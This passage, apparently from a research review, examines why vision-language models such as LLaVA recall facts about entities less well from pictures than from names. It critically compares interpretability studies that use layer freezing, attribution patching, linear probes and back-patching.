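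When the image tokens were frozen from layer 0, before the language model had processed them, LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of its recognised entities with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. For these entities, the output of the vision encoder and projection apparently contains enough information to identify the subject, even though it does not resemble the tokens of a name. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified more entities with each additional layer of processing, but it needed 4 to 10 more layers than the LLaVA-MORE models to reach the same level, and caught up with them when the freeze began at layer 13.

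Success under freezing is more informative than failure. If the model still names the entity, the frozen vectors must have contained enough information for the rest of the network to identify it. If it fails, the vectors may have lacked that information, or the later layers may have been unable to use them because they normally never receive vectors in that form at that depth.

The comparison between the encoders also has some weaknesses. LLaVA-MORE recognised fewer entities with SigLIP than with CLIP, so the higher survival rate with SigLIP could partly reflect an easier set of entities. Logos make up more than a third of the recognised entities with both encoders, and reading a brand name may take little further processing. With CLIP, the freeze ended at layer 20, but the swap experiment suggests that the model still relies on its image tokens until about layer 24, so it could have processed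 and read them after the freeze.

### Early identification without a smaller gap

If late recognition causes the recall gap, entities that a model can identify early should have a smaller gap, since more layers remain for fact lookup. Cohen and colleagues tested this by dividing entities into *early-identified* ones, which the model could still name with the image tokens frozen from one of the first five layers (0 to 4), and *late-identified* ones, whose image tokens needed more processing. They made this comparison only for LLaVA-MORE, because LLaVA-1.5-7B identified few entities so early.

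| Vision encoder | Group | Name questions | Picture questions | Recall gap (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early-identified | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | Late-identified | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Early-identified | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late-identified | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The models answered more questions correctly about entities they identified early, but the recall gap for these entities was no smaller, and in percentage points it was slightly larger. Accuracy was higher for these entities with names as well as with pictures, and the speed of visual recognition can't affect answers to name questions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models identify an entity early because they know more about it, and that early identification does not itself improve recall. If it did, accuracy should have risen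 for picture questions without a corresponding rise for name questions.

In relative terms the order reverses, and early-identified entities lose slightly less accuracy (41% against 44% with CLIP, and 44% against 50% with SigLIP). This could mean that early identification helps somewhat, which would support the late-recognition account. But each group contains only a few hundred entities, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference between their gaps. With either encoder, entities that the model can identify from the first few layers still lose over 40% of their accuracy when a picture replaces their name.

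The groups may also differ in their mix of entity types. With CLIP, the recall gap is much larger for landmarks than for celebrities, so a higher share of landmarks among the early-identified entities would increase that group's gap. The results for the two groups are not broken down by entity type.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the identity may be present early at the image positions but reach the words of the question too late to help with fact lookup. The bottleneck would then be the transfer of the identity. The late switch in the swap experiment is consistent with this reply, but they did not test it on the two groups separately, for example by checking whether the answer switches at the same layer for entities identified early as for the others.

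In the freezing experiment, "early-identified" means that the image tokens need little further processing for the model to name the entity, not that the model has already identified it at that layer. The model could recognise the entity only in the middle layers, when the last position reads the barely processed image tokens. The identity would then still form late, but at the last position rather than in the image tokens.

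The comparison is therefore evidence against one version of the late-recognition account, in which the gap arises because the language model spends most of its layers refining the image tokens. The gap could still arise because the identity, wherever it forms, reaches the positions where it is needed too late. But that would leave unexplained why the model fails to use information that is available early.

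### From naming an entity to recalling a fact about it

In every experiment that alters the model's activations, the question asks for the entity's name, not a fact about it. The factual answers in the comparison above all come from runs with unaltered activations. Naming takes a single step, which a model can leave until layer 20 and still output "Robin Williams". When the question asks for his spouse, the same model might read the picture earlier, or through different positions. The claim that too few layers remain for fact lookup is therefore an inference from the naming experiments, which don't require the model to look up facts.

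Studies of other visual tasks suggest caution here, because the route from picture to answer depends on what the question asks. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studied how LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies everyday objects, using 100 hand-picked questions such as "What is on the bed?" The researchers blocked the last position from attending to the image tokens around the object. When they blocked layers 1 to 10, the model kept all its correct answers. Blocking layers 15 to 24 had the largest effect of any ten-layer window, and the model kept 82%. Roughly the same layers matter for naming entities. But with the block in every layer, the model still answered 67% correctly, so much of the information must have reached the last position by another path, possibly through the words of the question.

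Neo and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction step to vectors from earlier layers to see which word each one most resembles. In photos with large objects, the image tokens covering the object matched its name most often at layer 25.7 on average, out of 33, though only 23.7% of them matched even then. This peak comes several layers after swapping the image tokens stops affecting the answer in the same model. If the timing is similar for everyday objects and famous entities, the model has mostly finished using the image tokens before they most often match the name, so the peak is a poor guide to when the model recognises what is in the picture.

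### Through the words or straight from the picture

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the words of the request play a larger role. They asked InternVL2-76B (2024), a much larger model with 80 layers, to describe 80 photos. GPT-4 compared the objects mentioned in the normal description with those mentioned when part of the attention was blocked. They measured the overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the original objects still mentioned and the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. The score runs from 0 to 1, but imperfect matching limits it to about 0.8 in practice.

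When the words of the answer could not attend to the image tokens, the F1 score was still 0.4. The model described the main objects using only the information that the words of the prompt, "describe the image", had taken from the picture. When the words of the prompt could not attend to the image tokens, the score fell to 0 and the model output an apology for being unable to describe images. Allowing access to the picture only in layers 20 to 40 brought scores back to between 0.75 and 0.81.

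In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kaduri and colleagues found that most of the transfer happened in layers 4 to 20. The end of this range agrees with the naming experiments, but the range starts much earlier than the sharp change between layers 15 and 20. Descriptions mostly mention common objects, which may need less processing than the identity of a particular person. In InternVL2-76B, the main transfer ends halfway through the network, with 40 layers left. This fits Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that deeper models have smaller recall gaps because they have more layers left to look up facts, but neither group measured the gap in InternVL2-76B.

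The identity of a famous subject can also reach the words of a request that doesn't ask about it. Kaduri and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B a picture with the prompt "describe the image" and saved the vectors of the prompt's words. The model then answered new yes/no questions using those vectors without the image tokens. Accuracy was 70% on questions about celebrities and 65% on questions about landmarks, compared with 83% and 90% when the model had the full picture. Guessing would give about 50%. Yes/no questions are easier than naming the subject freely. The saved vectors also came from all layers, so this result doesn't show how early the identity arrives.

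Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, help to reconcile these findings. They took pairs of pictures that call for different answers to the same question, and swapped the vectors at the image tokens, the words of the question or the last position. When they swapped the vectors at the words of an open recognition question at every layer, Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) still named the object in the original picture for 97% of photos and all the synthetic images. When the question was about where one object is relative to another, the same swap made 91% of answers on photos match the other picture. The last position therefore normally gets an object's identity directly from the image tokens, but relies on the words of the question for spatial relations. The main findings also held in InternVL3.5-4B (2025) and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

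However, recognition did not get worse when Salazar and colleagues blocked all attention from the last position to the image tokens. They then gave the model random noise instead of a photo and replaced the vectors at the words of the question with those from a run with the real photo. The model recognised 82% of the objects. The vectors at those words evidently contained the object's identity, and the model used it when it could not get it directly from the image tokens. Attention knockout can thus show what a model is able to do without showing what it normally does, and this also applies to the knockouts in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

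The swap experiment avoids that problem because both sources of information remain available. But if LLaVA-1.5-7B names people and places the way these models name everyday objects, the switch at layer 20 marks when the last position finishes reading the image tokens. We can then infer little from it about when the words "the subject of this image" first encode Robin Williams's identity. They could do so well before layer 20 while the model still takes its answer from the picture.

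The type of question could change this too. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, object recognition shifted partly to the path through the words. To answer a question about a spouse, the model has to combine an identity with a relation, so the question may resemble the spatial questions more than a request for a name. Swapping only the model's representations of the question's words, layer by layer, would test directly whether the identity reaches those words too late. None of these four studies did that with a factual question.

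## Whether the picture reaches the layers that look up facts

Venhoff and colleagues traced factual questions through the network. They compared three LLaVA-type models (LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, both from 2023, and LLaVA-MORE-8B, from 2024) with two models from 2025 (Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The LLaVA models answer far worse from pictures than their backbones do from names, while the other two lose little or nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude from three experiments that the LLaVA models recognise the entity only after the early MLP sublayers, where a text model looks up facts, have run. Cohen and colleagues also say that recognition comes too late, but their claim is less specific.

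### Too few layers left, or the wrong ones

Cohen and colleagues attribute the weaker recall from pictures to limited capacity, because the model has only its "remaining compute" to retrieve the fact once it has identified the entity. On this *too-few-layers version* of the late-recognition account, only the number of remaining layers matters. Venhoff and colleagues defend a *missed-layers version*, in which the model looks up facts mainly in particular sublayers near the start of the network. If the model identifies the entity only at layer 20, it has already passed those sublayers, however many layers remain.

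Late recognition could hurt recall because too few layers remain to look up the facts, or because the model has already passed the layers that store them. Both explanations predict better recall if a 32-layer model recognises Robin Williams at layer 2 instead of layer 20. Evidence that recognition comes late therefore supports both, as does evidence that supplying the identity earlier helps. Adding 20 layers to the top of the model would distinguish the two. The model would then have 32 layers left after layer 20 instead of 12, so recall should improve if the problem was too few layers. If the problem was missed layers, recall should change little unless the added layers also store facts about him.

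### Which sublayers matter for correct answers

In the first experiment, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the sublayers that a correct answer depends on. Activation patching could show this, but it needs a separate run for every internal vector it restores. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a method that needs only two forward runs and one backward pass to estimate the effect of restoring each vector. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each internal number would change the result.

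Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model normally and saved the output of every attention and MLP sublayer.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the input vectors that identify the entity. In a backbone these are the tokens of the name, and in a VLM they are the image tokens. If $S$ is this set of positions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the input vectors there, the noisy input is

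$$H_S + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha\sigma)$$

3. They measured how far the noise had shifted the model's predictions for the next token $w$, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$L = \sum_w p_{\text{clean}}(w) \log \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(w)}{p_{\text{noisy}}(w)}$$

4. For each sublayer and each position $t$, they multiplied the gradient by the difference between the clean and noisy outputs, added up the products over all components $d$ of the vector, and removed the sign:

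$$a(t) = \left| \sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_{\text{noisy}}(t,d)} \big( H_{\text{clean}}(t,d) - H_{\text{noisy}}(t,d) \big) \right|$$

The score estimates how much the divergence would change if one sublayer's output at one position returned to its clean value. Suppose the output has two components, which differ between the clean and noisy runs by 0.6 and −0.2 and have gradients of −2 and 0.5. Multiplying each difference by its gradient and adding the products gives −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3, so restoring the output should lower the divergence by about 1.3, and its score is 1.3.

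In every backbone, scores were high at two sites: early attention and MLP sublayers at the entity's name, and middle-to-late sublayers at the last position of the prompt. This broadly matches earlier findings about how text models recall facts. When given pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had both sites, with the early one at the image tokens. The three LLaVA models had only the later site. They answered these questions correctly even though the early sublayers contributed little at the image tokens.

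If LLaVA can recall a fact without the early site, it must have another way to retrieve at least some facts. If that other way works less well, this could explain why the model answers some picture questions and misses others. But Venhoff and colleagues traced only correct answers. To show that the failures occur because the early site is inactive, they would have had to compare correct and wrong answers within the same model.

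The amount of noise also differed between models. Venhoff and colleagues tried multipliers ($\alpha$) from 1 to 10 and chose the one that brought the divergence closest to 2, which usually made the answer wrong without making the output meaningless. The LLaVA models needed a multiplier of 1 or 2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed 6. More noise makes the clean and noisy outputs differ more, which can raise the scores directly and makes an estimate based on small changes less reliable. The early site in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore less certain. Gemma-3-12B needed a multiplier of 2 with pictures, the same as two of the LLaVA models, so stronger noise does not explain why it has an early site and they do not.

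With the sign removed, a sublayer's score also doesn't show whether restoring its output would bring the model closer to the right answer or push it further away. Nanda calls attribution patching "useful but flawed" and recommends it for finding hypotheses to test with stricter methods.

### Inserting the backbone's output into the VLM

The second experiment tests whether LLaVA fails because it misses the early lookup. If so, supplying the results of that lookup should repair some of its answers. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues selected 100 questions that the VLM had answered incorrectly from the picture but its backbone had answered correctly from the name. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early MLP sublayers at the name's tokens and inserted them into the same layers of the VLM.

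The VLM's input contains no name, so it is unclear where to insert the outputs. In *heuristic patching*, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much inserting them at each possible starting position would move the VLM towards the backbone's answer. They then inserted the outputs at the position with the highest estimate and checked whether the VLM now answered correctly.

Heuristic patching corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16%, and back-patching, which copied the VLM's own image-token vectors from later to earlier layers, corrected 13%. The 19-point margin over random positions is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.5 points if the results on the roughly 300 questions are independent.

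The content of the inserted outputs matters more. The prompt gave the backbone the name before the question, so the backbone could not have worked out the specific answer when it processed the name. But Geva and colleagues found that early MLP sublayers enrich a name with many associations at once, which for Robin Williams could include his spouse.

The insertion may therefore supply the fact as well as the identity. If so, it could correct an answer regardless of why LLaVA had failed to retrieve the fact. The result shows that LLaVA's later layers can often use the output of an early lookup, but it is weaker evidence that LLaVA originally failed because it recognised the entity too late.

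The 19-point margin measures the benefit of choosing the position well, not the benefit of the inserted content, because both methods insert outputs for the correct entity and differ only in position. The choice of position also uses information about the right answer. When the two models disagree about the answer's first token, the search favours the position that makes the backbone's token more likely and the VLM's less likely, and the backbone answers all of these questions correctly. Venhoff and colleagues do not report a control that runs the same search with outputs for an unrelated entity, which would show how often a well-placed disturbance corrects an answer by itself.

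In an appendix, they tried several ranges of layers for each model and found that success peaked and then declined as the range grew, which they interpret as a sign that the early MLP sublayers matter most. The search for a good position was available for every range, so it is less likely to explain the whole effect. However, replacing the outputs of more layers may also disturb the model more. The 35% comes from the best range for each model, apparently chosen on the same questions, so it probably somewhat overestimates success on new questions.

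The low figure of 13% for back-patching is only weak evidence against the idea that an early, fully formed identity would help. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, the researchers copied vectors from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. If these models recognise entities only in the middle layers or later, many of the copied vectors would not yet have contained a clear identity. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied vectors from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, so the vectors never returned to the early MLP sublayers.

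Some of the 300 failures may not be linking failures either, because LLaVA may have lost facts that its backbone retains, and inserting the backbone's outputs could have restored them. Multimodal training could also make the method look worse than it should, because it changed the VLM's weights, and the later layers may no longer be able to use the backbone's outputs fully.

### When the question's words reveal the entity

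In the third experiment, Venhoff and colleagues used linear probes to find out in which layers the identity of what is pictured becomes readable at the question's tokens. They took 2,500 pictures from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They gave GPT-4.1 the class of each picture and had it write a factual question about it. They then gave each VLM the picture and the question, averaged the vectors at the question's tokens in every layer, and trained a classifier for each layer to predict the class. They trained the classifiers on 20% of the data, about ten pictures per class, and tested them on the rest. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

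In the LLaVA models, probe accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy was high from the first layers and changed little after that. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these two models form a usable representation of the entity almost immediately, whereas the LLaVA models form one only after the early MLP sublayers.

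The high accuracy in the first layers is surprising, because the question's tokens have had few chances by then to take information from the picture. The wording of the questions could partly explain it. GPT-4.1 knew the class when it wrote them, and a question about an animal's diet or a vehicle's top speed rules out many classes even without a picture. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 its recent questions so that it would vary them, but varied questions can still reveal the class. Training the same probes without the pictures would show how much the wording contributes, but the study reports no such control.

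The results for the LLaVA models limit how much this problem can explain. If the wording alone made the class easy to predict, the probes should have worked in LLaVA's early layers too, since those models apparently received the same questions. A leak could still produce part of the contrast if the averaged vectors in Gemma and Qwen make the wording easier for a linear probe to decode. The late rise in LLaVA is the safer finding, because the wording is present from the start and so cannot explain why accuracy increases in later layers.

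The probes also test recognition of ImageNet classes, which are mostly kinds of animals and objects. Recognising these may require less processing than telling one famous person from another. The researchers did not check whether the VLMs answered the questions correctly, so the experiment cannot show that an identity readable in early layers leads to better recall.

The probe results are hard to connect with the tracing results because the two methods examined different tokens. Attribution patching found the early site of Gemma and Qwen at the image tokens, but the probes were applied to the question's tokens. In LLaVA, the identity could be present at the image tokens long before a probe can find it in the question, and the freezing experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that this is often the case.

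### Present early but in the wrong form

This early information may be in a form that the lookup sublayers cannot use. Venhoff and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare LLaVA's image tokens, as they leave the projection layer, with the input vectors that the backbone uses for words. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its average size was only about 0.06 to 0.08 in the three models. In the same appendix, they attribute the loss of recall to this misalignment "rather than insufficient computational depth alone".

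Low average similarity is not strong evidence by itself. An image token for Robin Williams should resemble the vectors for his name but not those for most other words. Two unrelated words may also have low similarity. The comparison would be more informative if it included similarities between pairs of words, or between each image and its subject's name.

A separate experiment shows more clearly how the form changes. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a CLIP vision encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a small text-only model with 26 layers. They trained only the linear layer between them and left both networks unchanged. They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a vector down into a small number of features, many of which have descriptions in words. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders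 on Gemma-2-2B, so the team could use them to find where in the model the image tokens began to resemble the features it uses for language.

The image tokens fitted the language features poorly until around layer 18. By then, the autoencoders reconstructed the tokens more accurately and with fewer active features, and GPT-4o judged more often that the description of one of the strongest features matched something in the picture.

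The test is an extreme case because the language model was never adapted to pictures. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-MORE, multimodal training also updates the language model, and its early layers may learn to use image tokens that do not resemble words. The autoencoders would not detect this because they learned their features from text. Still, the model in this test scored about as well as the original LLaVA-7B on several standard tests, so a model can answer questions about pictures reasonably well even when its image tokens pass through most of its layers in an unfamiliar form.

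If misalignment is the cause, "late recognition" describes the problem somewhat loosely. The information that identifies Robin Williams could be available at layer 0, but the early MLP sublayers would not process it as they process his name. This would also help to explain why the recall gap is about as large for entities that LLaVA-MORE can identify from barely processed image tokens as it is for the others. Their identity, too, would take a form that the early sublayers can use for lookup only after those sublayers had run.

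### Early sublayers in a LLaVA model

An earlier study, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024), appears to contradict this. It traced factual questions in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model and found that the early MLP sublayers were the most important. For some of the questions, Basu and colleagues took facts that Meng and colleagues had used to trace recall in text models, replaced the subject of each with a phrase such as "this building", and added a picture of the subject.

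They began by following the method of Meng and colleagues and adding noise, both to the image tokens and to the phrase that refers to the picture. When they then restored clean outputs, even in ten layers at once, they found no sublayers with a clear effect. They attribute this to the amount of noise, since a picture takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA and a name only a few. For their main experiment, they therefore left the picture unchanged and altered the question:

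1. In the clean run, the model received a picture and a question about it. One example is a photo of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, with a question about "this place".
2. In the corrupted run, it received the same picture, but "this place" became "Paris city". The picture was now irrelevant to the question, and the probability of the original answer fell.
3. The researchers copied the output of one sublayer, or of a few neighbouring ones, from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the probability returned.

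Copying the output of a single early MLP sublayer at the words "this place" restored much of the original answer's probability, with the strongest effect in layers 1 to 4. In Vicuna-7B, the text-only model that LLaVA builds on, the effect was strongest in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when the researchers restored at least five layers together. Basu and colleagues conclude that VLMs retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do. They found early sublayers with a similar role in a multimodal version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model.

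The two studies measured different things, however. Venhoff and colleagues disturbed the picture and kept the question the same, so their scores show where information from the picture matters. Basu and colleagues kept the picture and changed only the words "this place" to "Paris city" in the corrupted run. A sublayer can therefore restore the answer just by restoring the meaning of "this place". The question is then about the picture again, and the later layers can identify Vinson Massif and retrieve "Antarctica" as they normally would.

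The early effect therefore does not show that the fact about Vinson Massif came from layers 1 to 4. The mountain's identity would have had to reach the words "this place" almost immediately. Basu and colleagues offer some evidence that information from the picture arrives this early. In the first attention sublayer, the last 36 or so image tokens contributed strongly to the phrase. But measuring how much those tokens contributed does not show what information they passed on.

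Zhang (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reports that lower layers transfer general features of the whole picture to the question's words, and middle layers then transfer information about the specific objects the question concerns. So the image tokens can contribute early even if information about the entity's identity arrives later. The cross-patching experiment also suggests that the early information does not determine which entity the model names.

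Basu and colleagues then edited the model's weights to test whether the early sublayers store facts. For about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, they changed one early MLP sublayer so that its output at the last word of a phrase such as "this building" favoured the correct answer. The average probability of that answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when they rephrased the question. Editing layer 2 worked best among the early layers. Accuracy on unrelated picture questions fell by only 1.5%.

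This shows that an early sublayer can control the answer, but not that it normally provides it. Editing middle or late sublayers also worked, though less well, and Hase's work on text models had already shown that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. The unrelated questions came from collections about films and general knowledge. A stricter test would ask the edited question about a different building. If the edited model gave the same city for both buildings, the change would depend on the words "this building" rather than on the building in the picture.

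The results are therefore compatible, because LLaVA's early sublayers can be essential for understanding what "this place" refers to without looking up anything about the place. Some doubt remains because each study's method is weak at detecting what the other found. Venhoff and colleagues got their LLaVA result by adding noise to the image tokens, but Basu and colleagues found no important sublayers when they did the same. The method may therefore have missed an early site in these models, although the same procedure found one in Gemma-3-12B with a similar noise setting.

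Basu and colleagues also compared correct and wrong answers. In layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA, attention passed more from the phrase that refers to the picture to the last position when the model answered correctly. The difference is modest. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher value 63% of the time, while the model's own confidence is higher for the correct one 76% of the time. Still, the finding suggests that the route through the question's words matters for factual questions and that some failures involve a weaker transfer in the middle of the network. The finding is compatible with both versions of the late-recognition account, because it doesn't show when the entity's identity reached those words or where the model looked up the fact.

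### What deeper models should show

The two versions differ most clearly in what they predict about deeper models. The too-few-layers version predicts that extra depth should help even if the model always needs half its layers to recognise an entity, because a model with 32 layers would have 16 left for the lookup and one with 60 would have 30.

If the picture is recognized too late for the layers that look up facts, whether a deeper model helps depends on how the point of recognition changes with depth. Suppose the main lookup takes place in the first quarter of the network. If recognition always ends halfway through, a deeper model misses the lookup layers just as a shallow one does. But if recognition always takes 12 layers, a 32-layer model has already passed its lookup layers (1 to 8), while a 60-layer model still has three left (13 to 15). Kaduri and colleagues' results suggest that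 the first case is closer to the truth, since the main transfer from the image tokens ended at or somewhat after the halfway point in both a 32-layer and an 80-layer model.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller relative loss of LLaVA-1.6-34B (18%, compared with 39% in LLaVA-1.5-7B) to its depth. Its newer training alone probably does not explain the improvement, because LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a smaller model from the same series, still lost 41% in tests by Venhoff and colleagues. The larger language model may therefore have helped, but the reason could be its greater knowledge, its better pretraining or its number of layers.

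The Pixtral models show the opposite pattern. Pixtral-Large (124B) has a much deeper language model than Pixtral-12B but a larger relative loss (18% compared with 12%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that depth makes recall worse. Still, a very deep model can have a substantial loss, which would be unexpected if the too-few-layers version were right. LLaVA-1.5-13B has eight more layers than LLaVA-1.5-7B and loses almost the same share, although eight layers may be too few to make a visible difference.

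Good recall does not seem to require more depth either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about the same size as LLaVA-1.5-7B but loses only 7%. The probes suggest that it recognises entities earlier. This could explain the smaller loss either because more layers are left after recognition, as in the too-few-layers version, or because the identity arrives in time for the early lookup, as in the missed-layers version.

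The missed-layers version fits the 124B result better, while the too-few-layers version fits the 34B result slightly better. Neither group traced recognition in these larger models, so it is unknown whether Pixtral-Large identifies entities early or late relative to its depth. If it identifies them after its early lookup sublayers but with dozens of layers left, a shortage of remaining layers can hardly explain its 18% loss. If it identifies them within the first few layers, neither version explains the loss.

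## Explanations other than late recognition

The recall gap could have causes other than late recognition. The model could recognize the entity in time but represent it too weakly to retrieve the fact. It could process pictures with components that never learned the fact, or it could need to put what the picture shows into words before it can use that information. Leaving the name out of the question could also be enough to make recall harder. Several of these explanations could be true together with late recognition, and some of the evidence for them also bears on when recognition happens.

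### A late signal or a weak one

Ashok and colleagues examined how LLaVA-Vicuna-7B (2023) builds up its answers to picture questions. They made their questions multiple-choice with four options, so that the first token of the answer, a letter, shows whether the model is right. They then applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer to get the probability of the letter that the model eventually chose. This probability rose mainly in layers 15 to 25 in correct answers, but in linking failures it rose later and ended lower on average.

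This looks like late recognition, but a weak signal could produce the same curves. Suppose that in both cases the chosen letter starts to pull ahead of the other three at layer 15, and that its lead in the model's raw scores grows by 0.5 per layer in a success but only 0.1 per layer in a failure. If the other three letters have equal scores, a lead of $d$ gives a probability of

$$p = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 3}$$

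The success then passes 50% just after layer 17, while the failure does not pass it until layer 26. By layer 32, the success is close to 100% and the failure is at 65%. The failure looks late even though its signal began in the same layer as the success's.

The curves also track the model's answer rather than the entity's identity. In a linking failure, the model chooses the wrong letter, so a late rise shows when it settles on that wrong answer. If a model can't recall the answer, its curve may rise late on name questions too.

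Ashok and colleagues also compared each picture-question run with one in which the model received both the picture and the name. The vectors at the last position grew steadily less alike in failures than in successes. They interpret this as a sign that the internal state lacks the information to trigger recall, or contains too weak a signal. The comparison itself produces part of this difference, because their filter kept only questions that the model answers correctly when given both the picture and the name. The two runs therefore usually output the same letter in a success and different letters in a failure. The vectors in the last layers largely encode the letter, so they would differ more in failures whatever caused the failures.

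The analysis therefore shows that the answers are both late and weak, but not whether lateness or weakness causes the failure. Lateness could itself cause weakness, because an identity that appears late has fewer layers in which to affect the answer. Researchers could separate the two by amplifying the identity in the layer where it normally appears. If that corrected as many answers as supplying the identity earlier, weakness would be the better explanation.

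### Separate components for pictures and names

During text training, a model learns who Robin Williams's wife is from sentences that contain his name. The neurons that supply this fact may respond to the vectors of his name but not to those of his face, in which case recognising him earlier would not help the model recall her.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the components that models use for the same task in text and in images. The five tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B (both 2024) and Gemma-3-12B (2025).

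For each version of a task, they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that does most of the work. They ranked components with a variant of attribution patching and gave all components outside the circuit activations from a prompt with a different answer. They enlarged the circuit until it preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. Then they divided each circuit by position and swapped the parts between the text and image versions:

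| Position of the components | Overlap between text and image circuits | Result of swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Little loss |
| The last position | 38% | Little loss |

The overlaps are averages with chance overlap subtracted. The measure divides the number of components the two circuits share by the total number in either circuit, so it is low whenever one circuit is much larger than the other. For factual recall, the image circuit contained four times as large a share of the model's components as the text circuit. Even a text circuit entirely inside an image circuit four times its size would score only 25% before the correction for chance.

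The swaps are more informative. They suggest that the models process the question and output the answer in much the same way for both versions, and that the main difference is in how they process the picture. But the components at the image tokens also have to recognise the entity, which isn't necessary when the question gives its name, so we would expect a swap there to fail even if both versions retrieved the fact in the same way.

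Using separate components for pictures and names does not necessarily cause a recall gap either. Gemma-3-12B showed almost no overlap in components at the image tokens, yet it lost no recall with pictures in tests by Venhoff and colleagues. Its early MLP sublayers mattered for both pictures and names, which is compatible with the low overlap because a picture and a name can use different neurons in the same sublayer.

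Nikankin and colleagues themselves attribute much of the difference between text and images to timing. The image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the question has already taken information from them. Back-patching the image tokens raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average over the five tasks, or about 32% of the difference between text and images. Factual recall improved much less:

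| Model | From the name | From the picture | Gain from back-patching (points) | Share of difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 | 13% |

These gains come from the best combination of layers for each model. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, back-patching the text version as a control produced larger gains for more than half of the layer combinations.

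The differences in accuracy include entities that the models did not recognise, so they are not recall gaps. Pixtral-12B lost 38 points here but only 5 in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, which excluded such entities. Back-patching might therefore help more with linking failures than the table suggests. As it stands, the experiment gives little support to the idea that making developed image tokens available earlier makes facts easier to recall. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the models may need more processing at the question's words to identify the entity.

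### Dependence on words

A model might be able to use what it sees only after turning it into words. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* with matching tasks. The model sees a marked item in one image and must find the same item among four options in a second image, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some items have familiar names (a bicycle pedal, a star, a celebrity's face) and others don't (the joint between two bicycle tubes, a random squiggle, a computer-generated face).

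To check whether the model had the visual information it needed, the researchers also chose the option whose internal vectors were most similar to those of the marked item. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) without written reasoning, and the accuracy of this vector comparison in the model's best layer.

| Task | Answers, nameable | Answers, not nameable | Vectors, nameable | Vectors, not nameable |
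|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of objects | 53.8% | 40.3% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| Faces | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Shapes | 99.7% | 57.1% | 100% | 86.1% |

For faces, the lack of a name lowers the score by about the same amount in the answers and in the vectors, so the unfamiliar faces may simply be harder to tell apart. For shapes, it lowers the score by 43 points in the answers but only 14 in the vectors, so the model often fails to use visual information that it has.

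Shahgir and colleagues then trained two smaller models to name the squiggles, using tasks that never required them to match shapes between images. Accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% in Qwen3-VL-2B when the names were ordinary nouns such as "cup", to 70.2% with human names and to 62.8% with random strings. In Gemma-3-4B (2025), it rose from 30.5% to 50.5% with ordinary nouns, 41.0% with human names and 65.1% with random strings. Learning the names also gave the models practice in telling the shapes apart, which could have contributed to these gains.

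However, models can learn to match shapes without names. When the researchers trained the models on the matching task itself, both reached 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. They also scored 99% on small mazes, a kind of shape not used in training, so they had evidently learned to compare shapes directly.

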